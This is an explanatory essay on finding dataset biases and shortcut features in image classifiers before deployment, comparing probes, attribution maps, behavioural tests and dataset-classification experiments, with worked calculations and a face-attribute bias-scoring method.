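# Using internal representations to detect dataset biases before deployment failures

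## What dataset bias is and how one can look for it

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the examples in a dataset and the situations the dataset should represent. For example, a collection of animal photographs may have been taken mostly on sunny days, or a set of medical records may come mostly from one city. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, learn from examples, so they can also learn their peculiarities. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the right answer in the training data but has no dependable link to the task. A network that relies on one can pass its tests and then fail in use, as happened when chest X-ray models were given images from new hospitals. AI safety researchers worry about a related failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

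Developers mostly look for such problems with behavioural tests, which check only a model's outputs on chosen inputs. The alternative is a representation audit, which examines the network's internal features, or what drives its output, to find out what the model relies on. Whether an audit gives earlier or more reliable warning than a test is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of test.

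### How a network comes to rely on a shortcut

An image network passes pixel values through a series of layers. *A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases* (Risser, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical layer as a linear transformation with adjustable numbers called weights, followed by a simple non-linear function. The numbers a layer produces for an image are its activations, and the pattern they form is the network's representation of the image at that layer. The last layer turns the representation from the layer before it into an answer.

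Training usually starts from random weights. The network predicts a label, a loss function measures how wrong the prediction was, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After many thousands of these steps, the layers respond to useful patterns that nobody specified. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured this effect in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They trained simple classifiers to name the object in a picture from the raw pixels and from the outputs of layers at different depths. The error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The later layers hold no more information about the picture than the pixels do, but they hold it in a form that a simple classifier can use.

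This procedure does not favour the features a person would choose. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would all have fitted the training data, and a test on similar data cannot distinguish between them.

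Why the shortcut so often wins is easier to see in a small calculation from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. A quantity X₁ causes the target Y, and Y in turn causes a by-product X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

A least-squares fit that predicts Y from both quantities gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, the cause gets 0.09 and the by-product 0.91. The fit is statistically correct, because X₂ tracks Y more closely than X₁ does. But once something breaks the link between Y and X₂, the predictions become badly wrong, while a rule based on X₁ alone would still work. Other factors also push deep networks toward the easy feature. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning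 once it has found a simple predictor.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two sources of shortcuts in data. Some correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how the data was collected, for example when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Collecting more data of the same kind removes neither type of correlation.

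One also cannot tell from the data alone which correlations are spurious, because that depends on what the model is for. A model meant to recognise habitats should use the water and ignore the bird. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the research literature and found that researchers seldom use the statistical definition, a correlation without causation. Instead, researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it will not generalise, because a human would not use it, or because it does harm. An audit can show that a network relies on grass, but a person who knows the model's purpose has to judge whether that is a mistake.

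### Cows, camels and the size of the test set

The standard illustration of dataset bias is a classifier that tells cows from camels by their surroundings, green for cows and beige for camels. In Arjovsky and colleagues' paper this is a thought experiment, though later papers sometimes retell it as a real one. Beery, Van Horn and Perona made the observation behind it in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), when they gave photographs of cows to a commercial image recogniser. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but for cows on a beach its top five labels included "water" and "beach" and not "cow".

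Suppose a test set has 500 pictures of cows and 500 of camels, with 98% of the cows on grass and 98% of the camels on sand. The other 10 cows and 10 camels are bias-conflicting examples, meaning pictures for which the shortcut, here the background, gives the wrong answer. A model that uses only the background classifies 980 of the 1,000 pictures correctly but gets all 20 bias-conflicting examples wrong. A sound model that uses the animal itself, and is 96% accurate on either background, classifies 960 correctly, including about 19 of those 20. Anyone who chooses by overall score will therefore choose the wrong model. The sound model scores higher only when bias-conflicting examples make up more than 4% of the test set. If each animal appears equally often on both backgrounds, the background-only model scores 50%.

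With rarer exceptions, the test set may contain none at all. If a share p of pictures conflict with the bias, the probability that n randomly drawn pictures include no such example is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, that probability has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 2% the answer is 149 pictures, for 1% it is 299, and for 0.1% about 3,000. A handy approximation is 3/p.

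A tester may also meet an exception without noticing it. The sound model gets about 120 of 3,000 pictures wrong anyway, so one more wrong answer would not stand out. A wrong answer on an exception is informative only if someone has recorded the backgrounds and can pick out the exceptions. Very few exceptions are then enough, because a model that is right 96% of the time has only a 0.16% chance of getting two out of two wrong.

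All this assumes an internal test, which is a behavioural test on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data. Developers usually make one by shuffling their data and setting part of it aside. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys useful evidence. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is not a stable sign of a cow, and pooling the pictures hides that difference. If the collection contains no cows on sand, p is zero and no internal test of any size will expose the problem.

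### Three places to look

One can check the data for bias before training the network. The simplest check is to count how often each background appears with each label, but this works only if someone has recorded the backgrounds. Risser and colleagues distinguish projects that have recorded the sensitive variable, projects that have only related information such as captions or camera details, and projects that have only images and labels. In the last case, one can still train a baseline on input that lacks the intended feature, a check that Geirhos and colleagues recommend in general terms. For the cows and camels, that would mean removing the animals from the images and training on the scenery. A score near 98% would show that the shortcut is available.

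Data inspection can reveal a possible shortcut, but not whether a particular network uses it. In the star and moon example the network was fully connected, meaning that every unit has a separate weight for each pixel. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detector all over the image, could not have used location in this way. Data inspection will therefore flag some shortcuts that the finished model ignores.

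The second place to look is the network's internal representation. A linear probe is a classifier that an investigator trains on the network's frozen activations to see what information they contain. For a layer with activations h, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where softmax converts scores into probabilities and the investigator fits only W and b. Alain and Bengio compare probes, which leave the network unchanged, to thermometers placed at many points. To look for the background shortcut, one would label some pictures "grass" or "sand" and train a probe to predict that label.

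Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output, often as a heat map laid over the image. A map that highlights the grass and not the cow is a strong hint that the network relies on the grass, and nobody has to name grass beforehand. But the map shows only which regions matter, not why. If it highlights the cow, the network might be responding to shape, colour or the texture of the coat. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, also reports that different attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that some gradient-based maps highlight features to which the model is insensitive.

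The third place to look is the model's behaviour on better inputs than an internal test provides. An external test uses data from a different source, such as another hospital or dataset. Beery and colleagues ran a well-controlled external test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of pictures taken at those locations on other days, and 41% of pictures from nine new locations in the same region, with the same kinds of animals. When they trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping removes most of the scenery, yet the error at new locations was still more than double the error at the original ones, so scenery cannot be the whole explanation. External tests commonly show that something about the source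 matters without identifying what it is.

A tester who suspects a particular cue can compare pictures with and without it. *SpurLens* (2025) automates this comparison for models that handle both images and text. For Qwen 3.5, a recent model, it found that grass shifted recognition of the black grouse by 14.7 percentage points, while the cues tried for many other animals made no difference. The problem persists in larger and newer models, though it now seems to affect only some categories.

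### Encoding and use

A successful probe shows that a network encodes a feature, meaning that the feature can be read from the network's activations. This can be mistaken for proof that the network uses the feature, meaning that changing the feature changes the output. Networks encode many features that they do not use.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and built a version of the training data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a small probe (slightly more flexible than a linear one) to read tense from the sentence representations. For one of the networks, the probe was right 82.9% of the time after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on the all-past data, where guessing would give 50%. The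 probe's accuracy therefore did not show whether tense could have helped the network with its training task.

Much of the tense information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the team started the word vectors at random instead, probe accuracy on the same type of network was 61%. Most networks today start from a pretrained model, so they are likely to contain plenty of information that their final task never needed. Even an untrained network can make information easier for a probe to use. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

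The gap appears in language models too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that uses the layer 12 activations of Llama-3-8B to separate true from false statements with 94% accuracy, but the model can still produce a false answer.

Barez and colleagues set out ways to tighten the inference. One is a control task: train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A small difference means that the probe may be succeeding through its own flexibility. This helps to establish encoding. To establish use, one has to intervene. If w is the direction in activation space that the probe has found for "grass", one can remove that component from the activations,

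h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and see whether the network still answers "cow". Alternatively, one can copy the grass component from a picture of a cow in a pasture into the network's processing of a camel in the desert. If the answer moves towards "cow", the network uses what the probe found.

Neither intervention is always conclusive. The network may hold a second copy of the information, so removing one changes nothing, and removal may damage other features along the same direction. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a probe as a source of hypotheses and consider it improper to judge a model's safety from probing results alone. That seems right, and it means that probing provides the weakest evidence in an internal audit, although it is easy to do.

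### Yardsticks for comparing the checks

A useful comparison must cover what data each check needs, how early one can run it, how many real biases it finds, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether someone must already suspect the bias. A false alarm is an audit result that wrongly indicates that the model relies on a shortcut. The design of each method largely determines its data needs, its timing and whether it requires prior suspicion.

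| Check | What it needs | Earliest use | Must someone suspect the bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting features in the data | Training data with the feature recorded | Before training | Yes |
| Baseline on partial input | Training data | Before training | Roughly: someone chooses what to remove |
| Linear probe | Activations, and examples labelled for the feature | During training | Yes |
| Feature attribution | Usually the network itself, some inputs, and a person to read the maps | During training | No, but the reader must recognise the cue |
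| Internal test | Outputs on held-out data | During training | No, but the test shares the bias |
| External test | Outputs on labelled data from another source | When such data exist | No, but the new source must lack the shortcut |
| Chosen bias-conflicting examples | Outputs on pictures found or made for the purpose | During training | Yes |

Hit rates and false alarm rates have to come from experiments, and they are harder to measure than they look. Counting the biases a method missed requires knowing which biases were present, and people rarely know this unless somebody planted them. False alarms also add up when an audit tests many features. Suppose a network uses 4 shortcuts out of 200 candidate features, and an audit catches 3 of the 4 while wrongly flagging 5% of the other 196. It will issue about 13 warnings, of which about 10 are false.

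According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes come before changes in behaviour are retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism and then search for traces of it in saved earlier versions of the network. This shows that a warning was available, but not that anyone would have recognised it at the time.

Training a probe requires someone to suspect the bias first, so comparing the probe with an ordinary internal test is unfair. A probe for grass, for example, requires pictures labelled "grass" and "sand". With the same labels on the test set, a tester could pick out the 20 exceptions among the cows and camels and see that the model relying on background gets every one wrong, without examining its internal representations. An ordinary internal test is therefore a weak baseline for a probe. The case for examining internal representations is stronger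 where no bias-conflicting examples exist and nobody can easily make them, or where the method can reveal a shortcut that no one had thought to label.

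## Telling image datasets apart, from 2011 to 2026

Dataset classification checks for bias without requiring anyone to suspect a particular one beforehand. One trains a model to identify which of several datasets an image came from, then tests it on new images. If all the datasets were fair samples of the same visual world, the model could do no better than chance. If it does better, the datasets differ in some way, and at most one of them can be a fair sample. The check needs no labels except the datasets' names, and one can run it before training a model for the real task. It is harder to tell whether a recognisable dataset will lead to failures later.

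### Name That Dataset

In 2011, Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, took 1,000 training images from each of twelve object recognition datasets then in use. Deep networks were not yet dominant in the field, so the researchers represented each image with hand-designed features, such as a small thumbnail or counts of edge directions, and trained a linear classifier to predict which dataset it came from. The best classifier identified the correct dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance. Accuracy was still rising at the full 1,000 training images per dataset.

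Much of this is to be expected, because some collections held city scenes and others landscapes or single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from five datasets. The classifier still named the right dataset for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% by guessing. Side views were especially common in Caltech-101, and racing cars in ImageNet. PASCAL VOC showed cars from unusual angles, and cars in LabelMe were often partly hidden.

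They proposed four sources for such differences. Collectors choose certain kinds of scene. Photographers frame objects in habitual ways. For example, an image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. Annotators draw the boundaries of a category differently. Datasets also differ in their negative examples, the pictures that represent everything outside the category. A classifier for boats needs pictures of rivers and lakes without boats, or it may learn to recognise water instead. They measured this last effect by testing each car detector on cars from the dataset it was trained on and non-cars from six datasets. Performance fell by 16% to 20% for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, but did not fall for ImageNet, which had more varied negatives.

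### What a model loses on someone else's data

A recognisable dataset would matter little if models trained on it worked well elsewhere. Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of the six datasets and tested it on all six. Their score, average precision, measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one would score about 5 here, since 50 of the 1,050 test pictures contained a car. They summarised the loss as

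percent drop = (home score − average score elsewhere) / home score.

Averaged over the six datasets, the score fell 48%, from 53.4 on the dataset used for training to 27.5 on the others. Caltech-101 did worst, falling about 72%, from 96.9 to 26.7. PASCAL seemed to do best, falling only 7%, from 35.2 to 32.6.

The PASCAL figure makes the dataset look better than it is. The classifier trained on PASCAL scored higher on three other datasets (44.2 on Caltech-101, 43.9 on ImageNet and 39.4 on MSRC) than on PASCAL itself, but only 10.1 on SUN09. These differences are lost in the average, and the score on PASCAL was low to begin with because its pictures are difficult.

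The same effect makes some drops negative, meaning that a classifier scores higher on other datasets than on its own. A "person" classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other five datasets, and one trained on PASCAL scored 20.7 and 27.1. These gains came from easier test pictures, not from better recognition of people. The ImageNet classifier scored 76.7 on Caltech-101 and 61.0 on MSRC, where pictures typically show one clear object, but no more than 11.8 on the other three. Even on the two easy datasets, it did worse than classifiers trained on them, which scored 99.6 and 78.4. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) explained in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* why classifiers get low scores on their own dataset when its pictures show whole scenes. A picture labelled "people" may also contain a car, which confuses both the training and the scoring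 of a car classifier. Datasets of single objects have cleaner positives and negatives, so almost any classifier scores better on them.

The effect still appears in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), which measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Models trained on the ACRIMA collection of eye images had an AUC of 0.998 on ACRIMA and 0.681 on two other collections. In 6 of 90 comparisons, models had a higher AUC on another collection than on the one they were trained on. All six involved models trained on ORIGA, where the task was harder.

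Tommasi and colleagues also objected that a percent drop discards the size of the home score, since a 75% drop from 100 means something different from a 75% drop from 25. They proposed

CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(home − elsewhere)/100)),

where values above 0.5 indicate a bias. For the 2011 car classifiers this gives 0.67 for Caltech-101 and 0.51 for PASCAL. The scale is narrower than it looks: the difference cannot exceed 100 points, so CD always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. It also does nothing about easy and difficult test sets. A simpler remedy is to keep the test set fixed and vary the training set. On PASCAL's test, for example, Torralba and Efros found that one LabelMe car was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL car as training material.

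### The same game with web-scale collections

Over the next decade, dataset builders tried to make their datasets larger and more varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested whether this had made datasets harder to tell apart. Their main experiment used three collections: YFCC, with 100 million photos from Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from the web; and DataComp, with a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They trained a network on a million images from each. It identified the correct collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

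Twenty volunteers with a machine learning background found this difficult. They could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, but they averaged 45.4% accuracy and only two passed 50%. A network with 7,000 parameters (ResNet-50, the image classifier in Alain and Bengio's probing experiment, has 25 million) reached 72.4%.

Liu and He then tried every combination of three datasets from a group of six, and classification accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 combinations. The other four, with accuracies between 63% and 72%, all included both DataComp and LAION, whose builders drew on Common Crawl.

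A large network could in principle memorise which image belongs to which collection. As a control, Liu and He drew three pseudo-datasets at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise these when they were small, but it scored about 33% on new images, which is chance level, and with 100,000 images in each it failed to fit even the training images. For the real collections, accuracy on new images rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training images per collection to 84.7% with a million. The network had therefore found patterns that hold across each collection.

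They next trained a linear probe to name an image's collection from the features of a masked autoencoder, a network that learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images. The probe reached 76.2% accuracy when the autoencoder had learned only from ImageNet, and 78.4% when it had learned from all three collections. A network of the same design trained specifically to name collections did slightly better, at 82.9%. An image network can therefore encode where a picture came from without being trained to do so, though the probe cannot show that the network uses this information.

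Liu and He also tested whether technical traces, such as different levels of image compression, could explain the result. When they damaged all the training and test images, accuracy was 75.1% with strong noise, 78.1% with strong blur, 78.4% at 64 × 64 pixels and 68.4% at 32 × 32. A linear probe for ImageNet's object categories reached 27.7% accuracy on features from a network trained to identify which collection an image came from, compared with 6.7% on features from a network with random weights. They concluded that the network relied on more than technical traces, but could not say what it relied on.

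### Taking the images apart

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to find out by converting the images from YFCC, CC and DataComp into versions that each keep one kind of information, then training a new classifier on each version. Their accuracy on the original images is 82.0%, lower than Liu and He's because they trained for less time. Guessing would again give 33.3%.

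| Information kept | Version of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Original | 82.0% |
| Semantics | Map that assigns each pixel a class, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| Semantics | Paragraph-long caption written by a model | 66.1% |
| Semantics | One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Semantics | Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Shape | Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
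| Shape | Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Shape | Edges | 71.0% |
| Colour | All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Colour | One average colour for the whole image | 48.5% |
| Frequency | Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Frequency | Coarse structure only | 70.4% |

The accuracies cannot be added together, because the properties they measure overlap. An outdoor scene, for example, has typical objects, shapes and colours. Even a classifier that received only one flat colour per image did better than the volunteers who looked at the whole picture, partly because YFCC's photos are darker than the others. When Zeng and colleagues cut each image into patches 16 pixels wide and shuffled them, accuracy hardly fell, so the classifier does not need the overall layout of a scene.

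YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people in groups, DataComp has products and graphics on plain backgrounds with few people, and CC lies between the two. A simple regression given only a list of the objects in each picture classified the picture into the right collection about 52% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that semantics and shape are major parts of the bias. However, separate models produced the maps, outlines and distances from the original images. If those models work differently on small or blurry images, traces of image quality can remain in the converted versions. Zeng and colleagues shrank large images to 500 pixels on the shorter side but left smaller ones unchanged, so differences in size remained.

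### How much of the signal is image resolution?

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) attribute most of the signal to image size. They were puzzled that a network with 7,000 parameters could beat people by 27 points at a task that was supposedly about content. They plotted the images' original sizes and found clear differences between the collections. Most images around 100 pixels came from DataComp, and CC was the most common source around 640 pixels. Software resizes every image to 224 × 224 before the network receives it, but enlarging a small image and shrinking a large one leave different traces in the pixels.

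Three experiments support this explanation. In the first, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated textures with no content and gave them to three classifiers already trained on the real collections. Each classifier labeled between 75% and 83% of the 100-pixel textures as DataComp, and between 49% and 57% of the 640-pixel textures as CC. This is their best evidence because it changes the input to trained classifiers, and so shows that the classifiers use resolution. It does not measure how much they rely on resolution when an image also has content. Even without content, they assigned around half of the 640-pixel textures to the other two collections.

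In the second experiment, they shrank every image to 112 × 112 and enlarged it to 224 × 224, to blur the traces of the original size. The three classifiers' accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%, which is still about twice the guessing rate. Some of that loss must come from real detail that the shrinking destroyed. Liu and He's network still reached 78.4% accuracy on images of 64 × 64 pixels, where traces of the original resolution should be faint, although it was trained on a hundred times as many images.

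The third experiment used residual images. Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each image to 224 × 224, enlarged it to its original size and subtracted one version from the other, leaving only what the resizing had changed. Classifiers trained on these residuals reached 88% to 89%, better than those trained on the photographs themselves. This result is hard to interpret because resizing removes fine detail, such as lettering, surface textures and the edges of objects, so the residuals still contain some of the images' content. A classifier trained on residuals may also rely on different things from one trained on photographs.

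Their own plots contradict one of their supporting arguments. They suggest that more training images help because the network can better estimate each collection's mix of sizes. But the plots indicate that 2,000 images are enough for a nearly perfect estimate, while the accuracy Liu and He reported kept rising between 10,000 images and a million. Perhaps a network needs that many images to learn to read the traces well, but that would be a different argument.

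### Does the difference in content disappear?

Saleknia and Sabokrou go further and claim that the collections barely differ without the technical traces. To measure content alone, they used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give the same output for differently cropped and recoloured versions of an image. They compressed its features to 20 numbers per image and used the k-means algorithm to sort the images into three groups, without any information about the collections. With the most favourable matching of groups to collections, 46.95% of the images were in the right group. The same procedure recovered the ten object categories of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, with 81.8% accuracy, so it can find large differences in content.

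However, a linear probe on DINOv2's features reached 66.9%. The two results are compatible, because k-means groups images by whatever varies most. Suppose the features consist of two numbers. The first is near +5 for indoor pictures and near −5 for outdoor ones, and both datasets contain half of each. The second measures how plain the background is, with an average of −1 in dataset A and +1 in dataset B and a standard deviation of 1 in both. A probe that uses the sign of the second number is correct 84% of the time. With two groups, k-means separates indoor from outdoor pictures and scores 50%, no better than chance, even though the datasets differ in content.

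One of Saleknia and Sabokrou's own tests shows that clustering can miss a difference that the features contain. They enlarged DataComp images with a program that adds plausible detail, then compared methods for telling the enlarged images from the originals. A linear probe on DINOv2's features scored 76.6%, while clustering scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. They take this as evidence that clustering ignores technical traces, but nothing in the method limits such misses to technical traces. The test also counts against the probe, since some of its 66.9% may come from resolution.

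Results did not improve between three groups and ten, but photographs from the web cover far more than ten subjects, so using more groups might still help. The result also depends on the compression to 20 numbers, without which clustering accuracy was 40.0%.

The captions are better evidence because they contain no pixels. Zeng and colleagues could identify the collection from captions alone in 64% to 66% of cases. The captioning model might describe small or blurry pictures differently, which would reveal a little about resolution. They also had a single image generator draw new pictures from the short captions, so the original resolution could reach the classifier only through a caption's wording. The classifier still identified the collection with 58.1% accuracy.

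Content alone seems to support an accuracy of roughly 65%, though these numbers don't allow an exact breakdown of the 84.7%. The true figure for content may be higher, because captions omit much of a picture's style and composition. Resolution and other technical traces plausibly explain much of the remaining accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou are right that dataset classification overstates differences in content, but they have not shown that those differences nearly vanish. Among the images that clustering placed correctly, they found people and interiors in CC, products in DataComp and outdoor views in YFCC, much as Zeng and colleagues had.

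### From separability to failure

For preventing failures, the consequences of a difference between datasets matter more than its cause. In Liu and He's experiments, networks trained on one collection did better on another when the two were harder to tell apart. The measure was loss, where lower is better. On DataComp's images, a network trained on DataComp had a loss of 1.77. One trained on LAION, which is hard to tell from DataComp, had 1.79, and one trained on YFCC had 2.67.

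In general the link is loose, and a short calculation explains why. Let a be the accuracy of the best possible classifier for telling two equally large datasets apart. If both datasets label images by the same rule, no model's accuracy can differ between them by more than

2a − 1.

If a is 0.5, the datasets are indistinguishable and a model's accuracy must be the same on both. If a is 0.9, accuracy could fall by as much as 80 percentage points or not fall at all, so separability only sets an upper limit on the loss.

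Even the limit is hard to use, because nobody knows whether a given classifier is the best possible one, so failing to tell two datasets apart is only weak evidence that they are alike. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for CIFAR-10 by closely following the original procedure. Networks trained to tell the new test images from the old ones reached at most 53.1% accuracy, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If that were the best possible accuracy, image classifiers could lose at most about 6 points on the new test set. They actually lost between 3 and 15, apparently because the new pictures were slightly harder. The networks that compared the two sets had only 3,200 training images, so they probably missed a real difference.

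Datasets that can be told apart also often cause no loss of accuracy, so treating separability as a warning will raise many false alarms. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) divided photographs of household objects by viewing angle, so that the training images showed one side of each object and the test images the other. Their statistical tests easily detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The tests even detected a harmless difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant differently. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports four datasets of tabular records, on subjects such as credit default and hospital readmission, where several detectors separated old from new data with an AUC of at least 0.9. The drop in accuracy stayed below the study's threshold for harm, just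 under 5 percentage points.

How well classifiers transfer can differ even between two categories in the same pair of datasets. Tommasi and colleagues compared ETH80, which has pictures of toys, with MSRCORID, which has photographs of real objects. A classifier could tell the two datasets apart almost without error. Car classifiers trained on one dataset still worked well on the other, with an average precision of 90.9 in one direction and 93.8 in the other, but cow classifiers scored only 5.3 and 10.4. The low cow scores were partly due to the negative examples, since the 10.4 rose to 47.4 when the test used negatives from the dataset the classifier was trained on.

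How well an object detector transfers between two datasets can also depend on which one it was trained on. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on two collections of driving scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100K, and tested them across the two. Average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.275 in one direction and 0.025 in the other. How easily the two datasets can be told apart is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain such a difference.

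A dataset's signature becomes a shortcut when it is correlated with the label. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 image networks and found that linear classifiers could often predict technical details, such as the amount of compression and the type of camera, from their features. In one network, 70% of a photo's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). Such traces could help or harm predictions about content, depending on how they correlated with the correct labels. The resolution differences that Saleknia and Sabokrou call superficial could harm predictions in this way if a training set takes different categories from different collections. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes the differences between chest X-ray datasets mainly to brightness and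 texture rather than anatomy. These differences could mislead a diagnostic model if sick patients came mostly from one hospital. Counting the labels from each source before training would reveal such a correlation.

Dataset classification cannot find a bias that all the datasets share. If every collection takes its mug photos from image searches, the handles will point to the right in all of them, and no classifier can use the handles to tell the collections apart. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot assess a single dataset on its own.

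Researchers have therefore looked for ways to separate harmful differences from harmless ones. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) defines a difference as harmful when models that all do well on the old data tend to disagree with one another on the new data. This requires no labels for the new data. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a more direct check for anyone who can label a few images. Their method is to train a classifier to tell old from new data, label by hand the images it most confidently classifies as new, and measure the task model's accuracy on them. In their experiments this gave a good estimate of accuracy on the new data with a hundredth to a thousandth of the labels. The dataset classifier only selects the images, and an ordinary behavioural test shows whether there is a problem.

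## A face-attribute network examined without test images

In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018) looked for biases in a trained network using only its training images and a list of common-sense judgments. They avoided test images because these often share the bias of the training images.

Zhang and colleagues' main network recognised 40 attributes of faces, such as smiling, black hair and lipstick. It was an AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They trained it on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with a yes-or-no label for each attribute. The labels describe the whole image, so they don't indicate that lipstick is on the mouth. If people with lipstick also tend to look a certain way around the eyes, the network can use the eyes to predict lipstick, an example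 from Zhang and Zhu's *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018). When Zhang and colleagues covered the mouth in a photograph or pasted in a different mouth, the lipstick score hardly changed.

### From activations to a bias score

The network should recognise unrelated attributes from different evidence. For example, it should recognise smiling from the mouth and black hair from the hair. If it uses nearly the same activations for two unrelated attributes, it is probably using the wrong evidence for at least one.

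To find out what evidence the network uses, Zhang and colleagues took the activations x of one layer for one image. AlexNet consists mostly of linear operations and ReLUs, which keep positive numbers and set negative ones to zero. Close to any given image, the score Yᵢ for attribute i is therefore a linear function of the activations:

Yᵢ = νᵢ · x + βᵢ

The weights νᵢ are the gradient of the score, meaning how much it would change if each activation changed slightly. They differ from image to image. Most of them are small or noisy, so Zhang and colleagues kept only a sparse set of activations for each attribute, the same set for every image. They chose the set that minimised

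average squared error of the score + λ × number of activations kept,

where λ sets the price of keeping one more. Setting all the other weights to zero gives the attribute's weight vector vᵢ.

They then compared two attributes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

cᵢⱼ = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

A cosine near 1 means the same evidence raises both scores, a value near −1 means it raises one and lowers the other, and a value near 0 means the two attributes depend on different evidence. Computing the cosine for every training image that shows at least one of the two attributes gives a distribution, Q.

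The common-sense judgments come in at this point. Forty attributes form 780 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues judged 597 of them: 549 as unrelated, 18 as probably positively related, 21 as probably negatively related and 9 as mutually exclusive, such as black hair and blond hair. To turn a judgment like "unrelated" into an expected distribution P, they took the mean and variance of the cosines over all the pairs with that judgment and assumed a normal distribution. The last step is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

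KL(P‖Q) = ∫ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)] dc

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. An attribute's bias score is the average divergence over the judged pairs that include it. Each attribute appears in about 30 judged pairs, so one mistaken judgment has little effect on its score.

One weakness is that the expected distribution comes from the network under examination. Suppose the cosines of unrelated pairs average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and those of one suspicious pair average 0.3 with the same spread. If both distributions are normal, the divergence is 0.3² / (2 × 0.2²), or about 1.1. But if a bias had raised the average cosine of every unrelated pair to 0.3, the expected mean would also be 0.3 and the divergence would be zero. Zhang and colleagues assume that the network has learned most pairs correctly, so the method can find only exceptions to the network's usual behaviour.

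The divergence also depends on spread. In the same example, a pair with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have a divergence of 0.8 even if its mean were 0, as expected.

### Lipstick and double chin

The four attributes with the highest bias scores were, in order, "attractive", "wearing lipstick", "heavy makeup" and "double chin". The network's error rate was 8.1% for lipstick and 4.5% for double chin, both below the average of 11.1%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a low error rate does not guarantee a good representation.

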